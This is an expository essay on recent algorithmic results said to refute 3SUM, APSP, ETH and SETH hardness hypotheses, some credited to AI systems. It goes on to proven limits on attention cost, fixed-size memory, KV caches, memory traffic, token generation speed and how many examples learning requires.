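The algorithm solves a problem to which theorists had already reduced both 3SUM and APSP. The problem can be illustrated with two cities of N customers each and a much smaller number of products, D. The task is to count the products that both customers have bought, for each of N²/√D selected pairs with one customer from each city. Comparing the purchase records pair by pair takes about N²√D steps. Multiplying an N-by-D matrix by a D-by-N matrix gives the counts for all N² pairs in slightly more than N² steps, but most of those counts aren't needed.

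Claude's method starts from an algorithm by Don Coppersmith that, like Strassen's, breaks a matrix multiplication into smaller and smaller multiplications. It then skips every branch of the calculation that contributes only to unwanted pairs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams prove that about N²/D^0.063 steps are enough if N is at least D^18. With ten products (D = 10), each city would need at least a quintillion customers, and D^0.063 would be about 1.16.

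Theorists had published the reductions to this problem as evidence that it was hard. But a reduction from one problem to another is also an algorithm for the first, and it becomes fast once somebody finds a fast algorithm for the second. The same reductions therefore sped up dozens of problems at once. They don't help with problems that are only known to be at least as hard as 3SUM. For instance, it is now an open question whether a program can find three points on a line among n points in much less than n² steps.

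Theorists had already proved that 3SUM takes about n² steps for a program that learns about the numbers only by testing combinations of three at a time. If the program may test combinations of six, about n(log n)² tests are enough, though nobody knew how to choose the right tests quickly. The proven bound was correct, but it depended on a restriction that ordinary programs don't have to obey.

Improvements followed within days. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists a Lean-verified 3SUM algorithm from October 11 that takes n^1.962 steps. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* by Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) presented a method that avoids matrix multiplication, and refuted the corresponding hypothesis for sums of any odd number of terms greater than three.

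### How the satisfiability algorithms work

OpenAI announced its refutation of ETH on October 26, and Anthropic published its own a day later. Both algorithms count the settings that make a formula true, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. A program can count them by adding up one product for each of the 2ⁿ settings. Each product has one factor per condition, equal to 1 if the setting satisfies that condition and 0 otherwise.

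The amount of work depends on the order in which the program adds and multiplies. The expression (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)(c₁d₁ + … + cₙdₙ) has n² terms when written out, but a program that evaluates each bracket first needs only 2n + 1 multiplications. A similar shortcut can work for counting a formula's solutions. Suppose a formula with 60 variables has two parts that share ten variables and have 25 more each. For each of the 2¹⁰ settings of the shared variables, the program can count the solutions of each part separately and multiply the counts. That takes about 2³⁶ steps instead of 2⁶⁰, about 17 million times fewer.

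In hard formulas, the variables are so interconnected that no single order gives a large enough saving. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, explains how the new algorithms get around this. They rewrite the count as a sum of other terms, some with minus signs, and choose a cheap order separately for each term. Then they repeat the process on the new terms. One identity that Anthropic's proof and Fischer's share is, in its simplest form,

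u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ = u₁v₂ + u₂v₁ + (u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂)

This turns two products into three but can still reduce the total work. In the algorithms, each letter stands for a large table of numbers, and the swapped products can be grouped in ways that the original ones could not. When the program combines whole groups at a time, it can save more work than the extra product adds.

The savings build up slowly. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), each level of this recursion squares the size of the structure it works on but lowers the exponent only by a constant factor, which gives a running time of 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)). Ignoring the log log n factor, halving the factor multiplying n in the exponent requires raising n to the fourth power.

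Simpler proofs soon appeared. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) describes a self-contained 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who credit ChatGPT with helping them explore definitions and proof approaches.

Fischer also refuted the hyperclique hypothesis by mixing orders. Suppose we have a list of trios of musicians who have played together, and we want to find four musicians among whom every trio is on the list. Exhaustive search takes about n⁴ steps for n musicians. Theorists had proved that a broad class of algebraic algorithms also needs n⁴ steps if the whole sum is evaluated in one fixed order. Fischer's algorithm uses different orders for different terms and takes n^3.99999 steps.

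Some recent replacements for 3SUM-based lower bounds have also lost their support. In October, after the 3SUM hypothesis was refuted, *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) re-derived lower bounds for geometric problems from a hypothesis about finding four or more evenly spaced numbers in a set. Fischer's algorithm refuted that hypothesis in November.

### Integer multiplication

A similar belief about multiplication was overturned at about the same time. In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least on the order of n log n single-digit operations. In 2019, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found an algorithm that achieves n log n, and many people expected that growth rate to be the best possible.

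In a paper dated September 23, 2026, OpenAI went slightly below n log n. According to Big O Speedrun, its algorithm takes n(log n)^(1−δ) steps, where δ is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. For numbers a trillion bits long, this reduces the number of steps by less than one part in 10⁵⁴, even if the constant factors stay the same. By October 12, others had raised δ to about 0.0016.

### What the new algorithms save in practice

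The following savings come from the better growth rates alone, on the unrealistic assumption that the new algorithms have the same constant factors as the old ones.

| Problem | Size | New growth rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM, first algorithm | 1 billion numbers | n^1.9992 | 1.6% |
| 3SUM, October 11 | 1 billion numbers | n^1.962 | 54% |
| APSP | 1 million places | n^2.9995 | 0.7% |
| Four-musician search | 1 million musicians | n^3.99999 | 0.01% |
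| Integer multiplication, October 12 | 1 trillion bits | n(log n)^0.9984 | 0.6% |

For the first 3SUM algorithm, a tenfold saving would require an input of about 10¹²⁵⁰ numbers. The constants are also far from equal. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the constants in their algorithms "enormous" and say the algorithms may be impractical in their current form.

The satisfiability algorithms are even further from practical use. Even if the constant hidden by the O were 1, n log log n/√log n (with base-2 logarithms) would be larger than the 1985 algorithm's 0.694n for every n from 4 up to about 2⁸⁶, and no computer could store a formula that long.

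The version of OpenAI's algorithm in an appendix is exhaustive search below Szeider's threshold of 2^131071 variables and clauses. The version in the main text is exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. *Lowered crossover points* examines a family of algorithms built like Anthropic's and estimates that, even with the best choice of details, none of them can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

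Reducing an exponent from 2 to 1.9992 is enough to refute a hypothesis about growth rates, but none of these algorithms has yet made a practical program faster. A forecaster who used the hypotheses in September 2026 to predict how long real programs would take would have been right so far, even though the hypotheses are false.

That could change. The saving in the 3SUM exponent grew from 0.0008 to 0.038 in under a week, and methods that avoid matrix multiplication might also have smaller constant factors. For satisfiability, a usable algorithm would probably need a new idea, since the estimate of 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables already allows for better tuning.

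The hypotheses were weaker evidence of impossibility than most theorists had thought. The 3SUM hypothesis dates from 1995, and generations of researchers had failed to refute it. Those failures were partly evidence about how people search for algorithms, and AI systems can search in other ways. According to Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input, using 14 million output tokens. If that output were all English prose, it would fill roughly a hundred long books.

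Gasarch was right about the unique games conjecture, which OpenAI proved in the same wave of results. It limits how closely efficient programs can approximate the best solutions to many problems, but like the NP-completeness results, it does so only if P and NP differ.

### Bounds that may outlive their premises

Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the failure of ETH and SETH doesn't make their implications false. If "A implies B" is a theorem and A is false, the theorem no longer helps prove B, but B may still be true. Each of the many bounds derived from ETH or SETH therefore needs a separate check.

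Some of these lower bounds did fall, including the one for cluster editing. In this problem, one may add or remove up to k links in a network to divide it into separate groups, so that everyone in a group is linked to everyone else in it. The fastest algorithm had long taken about 1.62^k steps, apart from a term that depends on the size of the network, and ETH implied that the growth in k had to be exponential. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows that the growth can be slower than exponential. Besides the new 3-SAT algorithm, this required finding a translation of the problem into 3-SAT that keeps the formula small.

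For many problems, no such translation is available. The traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through n cities. A natural way to write it as a formula uses one variable for each pairing of a city with a position in the trip, so 30 cities require 900 variables. An algorithm that took only 2^(0.1v) steps for v variables would still need 2⁹⁰ steps on this formula, whereas the best direct method takes roughly 2³⁰. Fortnow notes that the satisfiability result gives nothing new for this problem. It also gives nothing new for Subset Sum, which is to decide whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a separate algorithm that lowers the running time for Subset Sum from about 2^(0.5n) to 2^(0.49n), which roughly halves the time for 100 numbers.

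Theorists can also save many of the old bounds by weakening them slightly. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the satisfiability hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. Under SH, satisfiability for a formula of length L takes more than 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for every ε above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because n log log n/√log n eventually exceeds n^0.99, n^0.999 and every other power of n with an exponent below 1.

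Brunner and colleagues prove that most reductions from 3-SAT still give a lower bound under SH, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. For example, ETH implied that finding a round trip that visits every point of a planar network exactly once takes time exponential in n^0.5, and SH implies that it takes more than 2^(n^0.499). They contrast this result with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

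As with ETH, the evidence for SH is that nobody has found a better algorithm. Gasarch suggests assuming that 3SUM takes at least about n^1.5 steps, and jokes that this will hold until AI finds an algorithm that takes n^1.499999.

### Orthogonal vectors

The most important hypothesis that has not been refuted is the orthogonal vectors (OV) conjecture. It holds that for every ε above zero, there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves OV for two lists of N vectors of length c log N in N^(2−ε) steps. Chukhin described it as still open in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (November 2026). The best known algorithm takes N^(2−δ) steps, where δ shrinks toward zero as c grows.

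The fall of SETH left the OV conjecture open. Williams's reduction turns a fast algorithm for OV into one for k-SAT, but no reduction in the other direction is known, so a fast algorithm for k-SAT doesn't give one for OV. The conjecture can no longer be defended by arguing that its failure would refute SETH.

The OV hypothesis has also lost other support. Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) showed that if OV has a much faster algorithm even for fairly long vectors, then so do two other problems on which nobody could beat exhaustive search at all. Fischer has now beaten exhaustive search on one of them, hyperclique detection.

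In early October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams gave reasons to expect that OV and satisfiability would need different techniques from 3SUM and APSP. Theorists had long known fast algorithms for 3SUM and APSP in more powerful models of computation, such as the one that allows tests on six numbers, but they knew of none for OV or satisfiability. The conjectured lower bound for k-SAT was still refuted the same month, so this difference gives little reason to expect OV's to hold.

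A related assumption could still support the conjecture for longer vectors. Under this assumption, no algorithm can cut the 2ⁿ factor in exhaustive search to 2^((1−ε)n) when formulas may have any number of conditions of any length. Brunner and colleagues note that the new algorithms leave this assumption open because they require conditions of bounded length. Williams's translation also works for formulas without that restriction, so if the assumption is true, no algorithm can solve OV in N^(2−ε) steps multiplied by a fixed power of the vectors' length. This bound doesn't cover the short vectors in the usual conjecture, because sparsification also requires conditions of bounded length.

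Chukhin proves, without relying on an unproved hypothesis, that circuits with any fixed number of layers need at least N^(2−ε) gates to solve OV when the vectors' length is a large enough power of log N. Each gate may combine any number of inputs, but only with AND or OR. This restriction matters a great deal, because such circuits need exponentially many gates just to determine whether a list contains an odd number of 1s, which an ordinary program does in one pass. The algorithms that refuted the other hypotheses rely on adding and canceling numbers, which these circuits do very badly. For large hypercliques, circuits of this kind also need nearly as many gates as exhaustive search, yet Fischer found a faster algorithm for ordinary computers.

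Theorists still use the conjecture. *Finding the Farthest in High Dimensions* (2026), a November paper on searching for the point farthest from a given one, derives its lower bounds from a version that also covers randomized algorithms. *Lower Bounds for Structured OMv, APSP, and Triangle Detection* (2026) relies on another unrefuted conjecture, the online matrix-vector conjecture. In the online matrix-vector problem, a program receives an n-by-n matrix of zeros and ones and then n vectors, and must multiply the matrix by each vector before seeing the next. The conjecture is that this takes about n³ steps in total. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted some variants in which the program gets a hint about the coming vectors, but not the original.

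## Attention, memory and data movement

The orthogonal vectors conjecture matters to AI mainly because of attention. Several papers argue that the time needed to compute attention must grow with the square of the text's length, whatever the algorithm. They assumed SETH, which is false, but their arguments also work from the orthogonal vectors conjecture. Other limits on attention need no conjecture, because they depend only on how much data a system must store or move.

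### Why attention costs about n²d

For each of the n positions in a text, a language model computes three lists of d numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To score how relevant position j is to position i, the model multiplies each number in i's query by the matching number in j's key and adds up the products. It raises e to the power of each score to get a weight. The output for position i is the weighted average of all the values.

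Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, count the steps. The scores take n²d multiplications and the averages another n²d, while the exponentials and divisions add only about n² each. A model runs many such computations, known as heads, side by side in every layer, and a typical head has a width of d = 128. For a text of 100,000 tokens, one head then takes 2.6 trillion multiplications. (A model that generates text compares each position only with earlier ones, which halves the work.)

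The queries, keys and values contain only 38 million numbers in total. A program has to read them, but that requirement alone doesn't rule out an algorithm that needs tens of thousands of times less computation.

### Using attention to search

The argument against such an algorithm is that attention can solve search problems that seem to require comparing every pair of items. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) shows how a single attention head solves one such problem, orthogonal vectors.

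In this example, each of n = 1,000 vectors has 30 bits, at least one of which is a 1, and serves as both a query and a key. The scores are scaled so that each position where two vectors both have a 1 divides the weight by n³, or a billion. An orthogonal pair therefore has a weight of 1, and every other pair has a weight of at most a billionth. The value of each vector is the number of 1s it contains. An additional vector of zeros has a value of 0 and always gets a weight of 1.

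If a vector has no orthogonal partner, its output is at most 1,000 × 30 × 10⁻⁹, or 0.00003. If it has one, the partner's weight is at least as large as the zero vector's, and the output is at least 1/2. Checking the 1,000 outputs therefore solves the problem. An algorithm that computed attention in n^1.9 steps would solve the orthogonal vectors problem about as fast, which the conjecture rules out.

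Duman Keles and colleagues had used a similar reduction for heads whose width grows faster than log n. Their bound covers both exact attention and approximations that keep every output within a fixed percentage of its exact value.

### The threshold on the size of entries

The example above needs very uneven weights. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) shows how uneven they must be. Let B be the largest absolute value of any entry in the queries and keys, and divide every score by the width d, so that no score exceeds B². When d is about log n, the difficulty changes abruptly as B reaches about √(log n).

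Below that size, no small group of positions can dominate an average, and a program can replace the exponential with a polynomial. Suppose d = 1 and 1 + s + s²/2 is accurate enough for e^s. With query q, keys kⱼ and values vⱼ, the weighted sum becomes

Σvⱼ + q · Σkⱼvⱼ + (q²/2) · Σkⱼ²vⱼ

The three sums are the same for every query, so a program computes them once and then needs only a few steps per position. The total number of steps therefore grows almost in proportion to n. This result does not depend on any unproven hypothesis.

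Approximating the exponential in attention with a polynomial has limited use because wider heads need far more sums. At a width of 128, a polynomial of degree two has 8,385 terms and one of degree four has about 12 million, so the degree-four polynomial could save computation only for texts of many millions of tokens. The degree-two polynomial is already inaccurate at a score of 3, where it gives 8.5 instead of 20.1.

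Once B reaches about √(log n), one position can outweigh all the others together. In a text of a million tokens, that position needs a score about 14 higher than the rest, since e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. Alman and Song proved that, under SETH, no algorithm can compute attention very accurately at this threshold in n^(2−q) steps, for any fixed q above zero. Their reduction starts from two sets of binary vectors and uses the largest attention weights to find a pair that is almost as close as the closest one. *Support Basis*, by Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, reports that the assumption of small entries rarely holds in practice, so real models are mostly above the threshold.

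Alman and Song's theorem covers only algorithms that compute attention very accurately. It didn't exclude a linear-time algorithm with an error of n⁻¹⁰⁰, which would be too small for anyone to notice. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, September 2026) closed this gap. If all values lie between 0 and 1, answering 1/2 everywhere is never wrong by more than 1/2. The paper proved that, under SETH, no algorithm that takes n^(2−q) steps can guarantee a smaller error on all inputs. Even if an algorithm first spends a long time organizing the stored keys and values, each new token would still take nearly n steps in the worst case.

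SETH was refuted a month later, but *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors* (2018) had already shown that closest-pair problems of this kind are as hard as the orthogonal vectors problem, so the orthogonal vectors conjecture can replace SETH as the hardness assumption.

| Result | What it rules out | Original assumption | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duman Keles and colleagues | Exact attention in n^(2−ε) steps | SETH | The bound, if the orthogonal vectors conjecture is true |
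| Alman and Song | Very accurate attention in n^(2−ε) steps, for larger entries | SETH | The same, plus the fast algorithm for small entries, which is unconditional |
| Alman and Yu | Finding similar documents with any model that takes n^(2−ε) steps | SETH or orthogonal vectors | The bound, under the second assumption |
| Haverbeck and colleagues | Any useful guarantee in n^(2−ε) steps, for larger entries | SETH | The bound, if the orthogonal vectors conjecture is true |

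Chukhin's unconditional bounds for restricted circuits also cover short vectors if the circuits have only three layers of gates. Such a circuit needs on the order of N² connections to solve the orthogonal vectors problem, even when the vectors are slightly longer than log₂ N.

Even if the conjecture is true, a forecaster can't derive a number from these results, because the conjecture concerns only exponents. The results also require the width to grow with the length of the text, whereas developers use a fixed width. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) gives an algorithm for fixed widths that works however large the entries are. Apart from logarithmic factors, it takes about n steps for widths of 2 and 3, n^(4/3) for 4 and 5, and n^(3/2) for 6 and 7.

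The advantage shrinks as heads get wider. At a width of 128 the exponent is 1.969, which would reduce the number of steps for a million tokens by a factor of only 1.5, even if the constants and logarithmic factors were no worse than in the direct method. Huang and Chen also prove that a better exponent for any width from 4 upward would give a faster algorithm for a classical geometric problem, finding the best-matching key for each query. Geometers have not improved its exponent since the 1990s.

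### Replacing attention with something cheaper

Alman and Yu's theorem concerns the task of finding the two most similar documents among n, measured by the keywords they share. A system that uses attention can do this. If the orthogonal vectors conjecture is true, every system that takes n^(2−ε) steps gets the answer wrong for some large collections, whether it approximates attention or uses a completely different design.

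The theorem applies to the total work, including anything a model writes before answering. A model whose steps each take little computation can therefore take more of them. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025), a survey of alternative designs, cites a proof that a transformer (the standard attention-based design) with a fixed number of layers can, by writing out T intermediate steps, solve any problem that a circuit of T gates solves.

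A model can also use an ordinary program to make the comparison. With 1,000 documents and 10,000 keywords, there are 499,500 pairs of documents to compare. A processor that compares 64 bits at a time needs about 78 million steps, which takes one core well under a second. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10¹⁷ operations to read the documents, at 500 tokens each. The quadratic part, comparing the pairs, therefore takes roughly a billionth as much computation as the linear part, reading the documents, so for this task the lower bound hardly affects what an AI system can do.

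### What a fixed-size memory can hold

Many of the designs that need less computation read a text from left to right and update a fixed-size memory at each token, so the computation per token stays the same however long the text is. We can use a counting argument to show limits on what such a model can do.

Suppose a model reads L random tokens from a vocabulary of V, keeps S bits, and must then reproduce the text. S bits can be in at most 2^S states, and the model writes one text from each state. It can therefore reproduce at most 2^S of the V^L possible texts, so it needs at least L log₂ V bits to reproduce all of them.

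With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, log₂ V is 17, so storing 100,000 tokens takes 1.7 million bits, or about 210 kilobytes. A model with half that memory could reproduce only one in 2^850,000 possible texts of that length. This limit doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, and more training or a better update rule can't change it. The model can avoid it only by rereading the text, or by learning the question before reading so that it needs to store only what is relevant.

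Samy Jelassi and colleagues published this argument, along with experiments, in *Repeat After Me* (2024). One experiment compared how well transformers and Mamba, a design with a fixed-size memory, could look up numbers in a phone book. When the book had more than about 70 entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion.

The counting bound doesn't explain that failure. Mamba's memory at this size consists of about 5.2 million numbers. At 16 bits each, they could hold nearly five million random tokens, whereas 70 phone numbers take up only about 1,600 bits. The model had ample room but had not learned to use it well, partly because it must select what to keep before the question arrives. Better software might therefore improve recall by a large factor before reaching the proven limit.

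Attention keeps the keys and values of every earlier token in a KV cache, which grows with the text. Themistoklis Haris and Krzysztof Onak proved in 2025 that any algorithm that generates text with attention needs memory proportional to nd, where n is the number of tokens so far and d is the dimension of each key and value, if d is at least of order log n. Roughly, one can choose n keys that are almost at right angles to each other and store arbitrary bits in the values. A query that is a large multiple of one key then returns almost exactly that key's value. Such queries can recover all nd bits from the algorithm's memory, so the memory must contain them.

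This proof assumes that the keys and values are arbitrary, but a trained model computes them from the text. Meta's Llama 3 70B, from 2024, stores 328 kilobytes per token, so its cache for 100,000 tokens takes about 33 gigabytes, while the tokens themselves fit into 210 kilobytes. In principle, a program could keep only the text and recompute everything else when needed, but this would take an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers have found compromises that take less. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its V2 model, which stores a compressed version of the keys and values, needed 93.3% less cache than the company's previous model.

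### The traffic between slow and fast memory

Chips have a small, fast memory beside their arithmetic units and a large, slow one further away. In 1981, Hong Jia-Wei and H. T. Kung showed that a program multiplying n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method must move on the order of n³/√M numbers between the two, where M is how many numbers the fast memory can hold.

A good program for multiplying two n × n matrices keeps a square block of the result, about √M numbers on each side, in fast memory that holds M numbers. It repeatedly reads √M numbers from each input matrix and performs M multiplications with them. Each number takes part in √M multiplications, so the program reads about 2n³/√M numbers. Each of the 132 processors on an H100 has fast memory for roughly 100,000 16-bit numbers. With M = 100,000 and n = 4,096, the program reads about 435 million numbers, compared with 137 billion if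 it used each number it read in only one multiplication.

The proof that no program can do much better divides a program's run into phases in which it moves M numbers. In each phase, the program can use at most 2M entries of each matrix, the M it already held and the M it moved. If the n³ multiplications are the cells of a cube, the entries they use are the shadows those cells cast on three of its sides. A set of cells whose three shadows each cover at most 2M cells contains at most (2M)^(3/2) cells, as many as a cube with faces of that size. A phase can therefore include at most (2M)^(3/2) multiplications, so the program needs at least n³/(2M)^(3/2) phases and moves at least about n³/(2.8√M) numbers. In the example, that is 77 million. Later proofs closed most of the gap between this bound and the 435 million.

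Hong and Kung's theorem assumes that the program performs all n³ multiplications. Strassen's method performs fewer, and the corresponding bound, M(n/√M)^2.807, is about 39% lower at these sizes, ignoring constant factors. The theorem therefore limits only how well engineers can schedule the n³ algorithm. That limit is strong, since halving the traffic requires four times as much fast memory.

The same kind of bound exists for attention. Programs used to write all n² scores to slow memory and read them back. For 100,000 tokens, that is 10 billion numbers, or 20 gigabytes, per head. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues released in 2022, processes the queries, keys and values in blocks and keeps running totals, so the scores never leave fast memory. It moves on the order of n²d²/M numbers, where d is the head dimension and M is how many numbers fast memory can hold. In this example,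 that is about 1.6 billion.

Barna Saha and Christopher Ye proved in *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?* (2024) that this is optimal up to a constant factor whenever M is at least d². At d = 128, d² is 16,384, so the condition holds on current chips. For smaller fast memories, they found a better algorithm and proved it optimal too. Unlike Hong and Kung's theorem, theirs also holds for programs that use fast matrix multiplication. But it covers only programs that compute all n² scores, so a program that skips most of them can move less data.

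A lower bound with an unspecified constant factor leaves room for practical gains, and engineers have found some. FlashAttention-3, from 2024, reached up to 75% of an H100's peak arithmetic rate with 16-bit numbers. From 75%, better scheduling can make the same computation at most a third faster.

### Reading the weights to produce one token

A model writes text one token at a time, and each token depends on all the parameters. The chips have to fetch the parameters from slow memory again for every token, because the fast memory is far too small to hold them.

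A 100-billion-parameter model stored as 16-bit numbers and divided among four H100s takes up 50 gigabytes on each chip. Generating a token requires each chip to read all 50 gigabytes, which takes 15 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second, so a single user gets at most 67 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.05 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

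If the chips process 300 conversations in one batch, they read each parameter once per step and use it for 300 tokens. A step still takes about 15 milliseconds, but output rises to about 20,000 tokens per second. Reading and arithmetic now take equally long, so larger batches would not increase output further.

The KV cache limits batch size because each conversation needs its own. At Llama 3 70B's cache size per token, 300 conversations of 10,000 tokens each need 980 gigabytes, three times the total memory of the four chips. A smaller cache is so useful because it allows larger batches and reduces the amount of data read from memory.

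For a software intelligence explosion, the cost of reading weights restricts how fast one AI researcher can think more than how many can work in parallel. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts with AI systems that think 30 times as fast as people, and batching does nothing for the speed of a single one. A developer could spread the parameters over more chips, store them in fewer bits, or use a mixture-of-experts model, which reads only some of them for each token. (In a large batch, different tokens need different experts, so the chips end up reading most of the parameters anyway.)

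Speculative decoding also gets around the limit. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens. Google researchers introduced the method and used it to make a model two to three times faster without changing the distribution of its output. The minimum of one full reading per token applies only when the model generates text strictly one token at a time.

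### How models with cheaper attention perform

Since 2025, several companies have released large models that replace some or all of standard attention, mainly with sparse or linear attention. Sparse attention computes the full comparison only for selected positions. Linear attention drops the exponential, so a head can add each new key and value to a fixed-size table of about d² numbers instead of storing them separately. Most models with linear attention are hybrids that keep full attention in some layers.

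| Model | Design | Reported saving | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | Each position attends to 2,048 others | Prices cut by more than half | 85.0 on MMLU-Pro, the same as with full attention; 79.9 on GPQA Diamond, down from 80.7 |
| Kimi Linear, October 2025 | Three linear layers for each full one | Up to 75% less cache and six times the output at a million tokens | 84.3 on RULER, against 81.3 with full attention |
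| MiniMax-M1, June 2025 | Seven linear layers for each full one | A quarter of the arithmetic of DeepSeek-R1 when writing 100,000 tokens | MiniMax returned to full attention in its next model |

MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond test knowledge and reasoning, mostly with short questions, so they measure little about how well a model handles long texts. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine facts scattered through a long text, a task that the lower bounds predict will be difficult. Kimi Linear scored slightly higher on RULER than a full-attention model that its developer, Moonshot AI, trained in the same way.

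These designs are consistent with the lower bounds because they reduce the quadratic computation without eliminating it. In DeepSeek's model, a small component still scores every pair of positions, using low-precision numbers, and selects 2,048 positions for each token's full attention computation. At 128,000 tokens, this reduces the number of full comparisons about 64-fold. In Kimi Linear, every fourth layer still compares all positions, so the arithmetic for attention falls by at most a factor of four, even for extremely long texts. The larger gain in throughput comes mainly from the smaller cache.

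MiniMax's experience is evidence that the savings reduce a model's capability. The company said in October 2025 that its hybrid had matched full attention on the usual benchmarks, but that larger versions were clearly weaker at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. Moonshot's results suggest the opposite, though the two companies used different kinds and proportions of linear attention. Nvidia also chose a hybrid for its Nemotron 3 models, including Super, which combines Mamba layers with a few attention layers.

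How much all this can improve software efficiency depends on the length of the text. In a model that represents each token by 8,000 numbers, eliminating attention entirely would cut the arithmetic by about 6% at 4,000 tokens, by half at 64,000, and by a factor of 17 at a million.

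## How much data and how many training steps learning requires

Developers could also save computation by training on less text. A method that learned the same skills from a thousandth of the text would save about as much as the best possible algorithm for multiplying matrices with 4,096 rows. Several theorems set a minimum number of examples for a learning task. These theorems hold even for programs with unlimited computing power and don't depend on any unproved hypothesis.

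### Telling two coins apart

Suppose a coin is either fair or comes up heads with probability 1/2 + ε, and a program must tell which from a series of tosses. Its only evidence is how much more probable the series is with one coin than with the other. Heads is 1 + 2ε times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one, and tails is 1 − 2ε times as probable. One head and one tail therefore nearly cancel, so the evidence depends on how far heads outnumber tails.

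In m tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √m. A biased coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε produces 2εm more heads than tails on average, which stands out from chance differences only when m is at least on the order of 1/ε². With ε = 0.01 and 100 tosses, getting ten more heads than tails is only 1.2 times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one, and no rule for interpreting the tosses can reliably tell the coins apart from such weak evidence. Deciding correctly 95% of the time, whichever coin it is, takes about 2.7/ε² tosses, which is 27,000 for ε = 0.01 and 2.7 million for ε = 0.001.

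AI researchers face this bound in their own experiments. If they score each answer only as right or wrong, they need about 27,000 independent test questions to tell a model with 50% accuracy from one with 51%. They can use fewer questions if they measure something more informative, such as the probability the model gives to each correct answer.

### Learning a rule from labeled examples

In 1984, Leslie Valiant proposed a general model of learning called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". A program receives random examples with correct yes-or-no labels and has to find a rule for labeling new ones. The correct rule is assumed to belong to a given class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program's rule must mislabel at most a fraction ε of new examples, whichever rule in the class is correct and however the examples are distributed.

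The number of examples needed depends mainly on the VC dimension, d, of the class of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, if each rule labels exam marks "yes" above some cutoff and "no" otherwise, d is 1. Any single mark can get either label, depending on the cutoff, but no cutoff labels the lower of two marks "yes" and the higher "no". If each rule has two cutoffs and labels only the marks between them "yes", d is 2.

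*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) gives the lower bound on the number of training examples as the larger of (d − 1)/(32ε) and ((1 − ε)/ε) × ln(1/δ), for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100. If d is a million and the program may mislabel 1% of new examples (ε = 0.01), it needs at least 3.1 million training examples.

A proof in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) uses a distribution in which one common input makes up a fraction 1 − 4ε of the examples, and d rare inputs share the remaining 4ε equally. The class allows every combination of labels on the rare inputs, so knowing some of the labels doesn't help predict the others. The program can only guess the labels it hasn't seen, and it gets about half of them wrong. To keep its total error to ε, it must see at least half of the rare inputs. Since only a fraction 4ε of the examples are rare,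 collecting d/2 of them takes about d/(8ε) examples.

For decades, the best general methods needed up to log(1/ε) times as many examples as this bound. Hanneke removed that factor with an algorithm that takes a majority vote among rules trained on overlapping parts of the data. In this model of learning, better software can therefore reduce the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor.

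When no rule in the class is perfect, the number of examples needed grows as d/ε², for much the same reason as with the coins. In that case, choosing the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training data is optimal up to a constant factor, according to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026).

*Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* (Grigoryan, 2026) explains that the VC dimension of a neural network is roughly its number of parameters. A class of rules with a VC dimension of a billion would need about 3 billion examples for an error rate of 1%. This bound applies to the hardest rule in the class, which may not be one that anyone wants to learn. Grigoryan considers the bound loose for deep learning, because training tends to settle on simple rules instead of using everything the network could represent.

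### No free lunch

In the extreme case, the class contains every possible rule. For example, there are eight three-bit inputs and 256 ways to label them "yes" or "no". After a program has seen the labels of five inputs, eight labelings are still possible. Each unseen input is labeled "yes" in four of these, so any prediction for that input is correct in half of them.

David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this result. Averaged over all labelings, every learning algorithm gets 50% of the unseen examples right. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes another version, in which for every algorithm there is a task on which it probably does badly but which another algorithm does perfectly.

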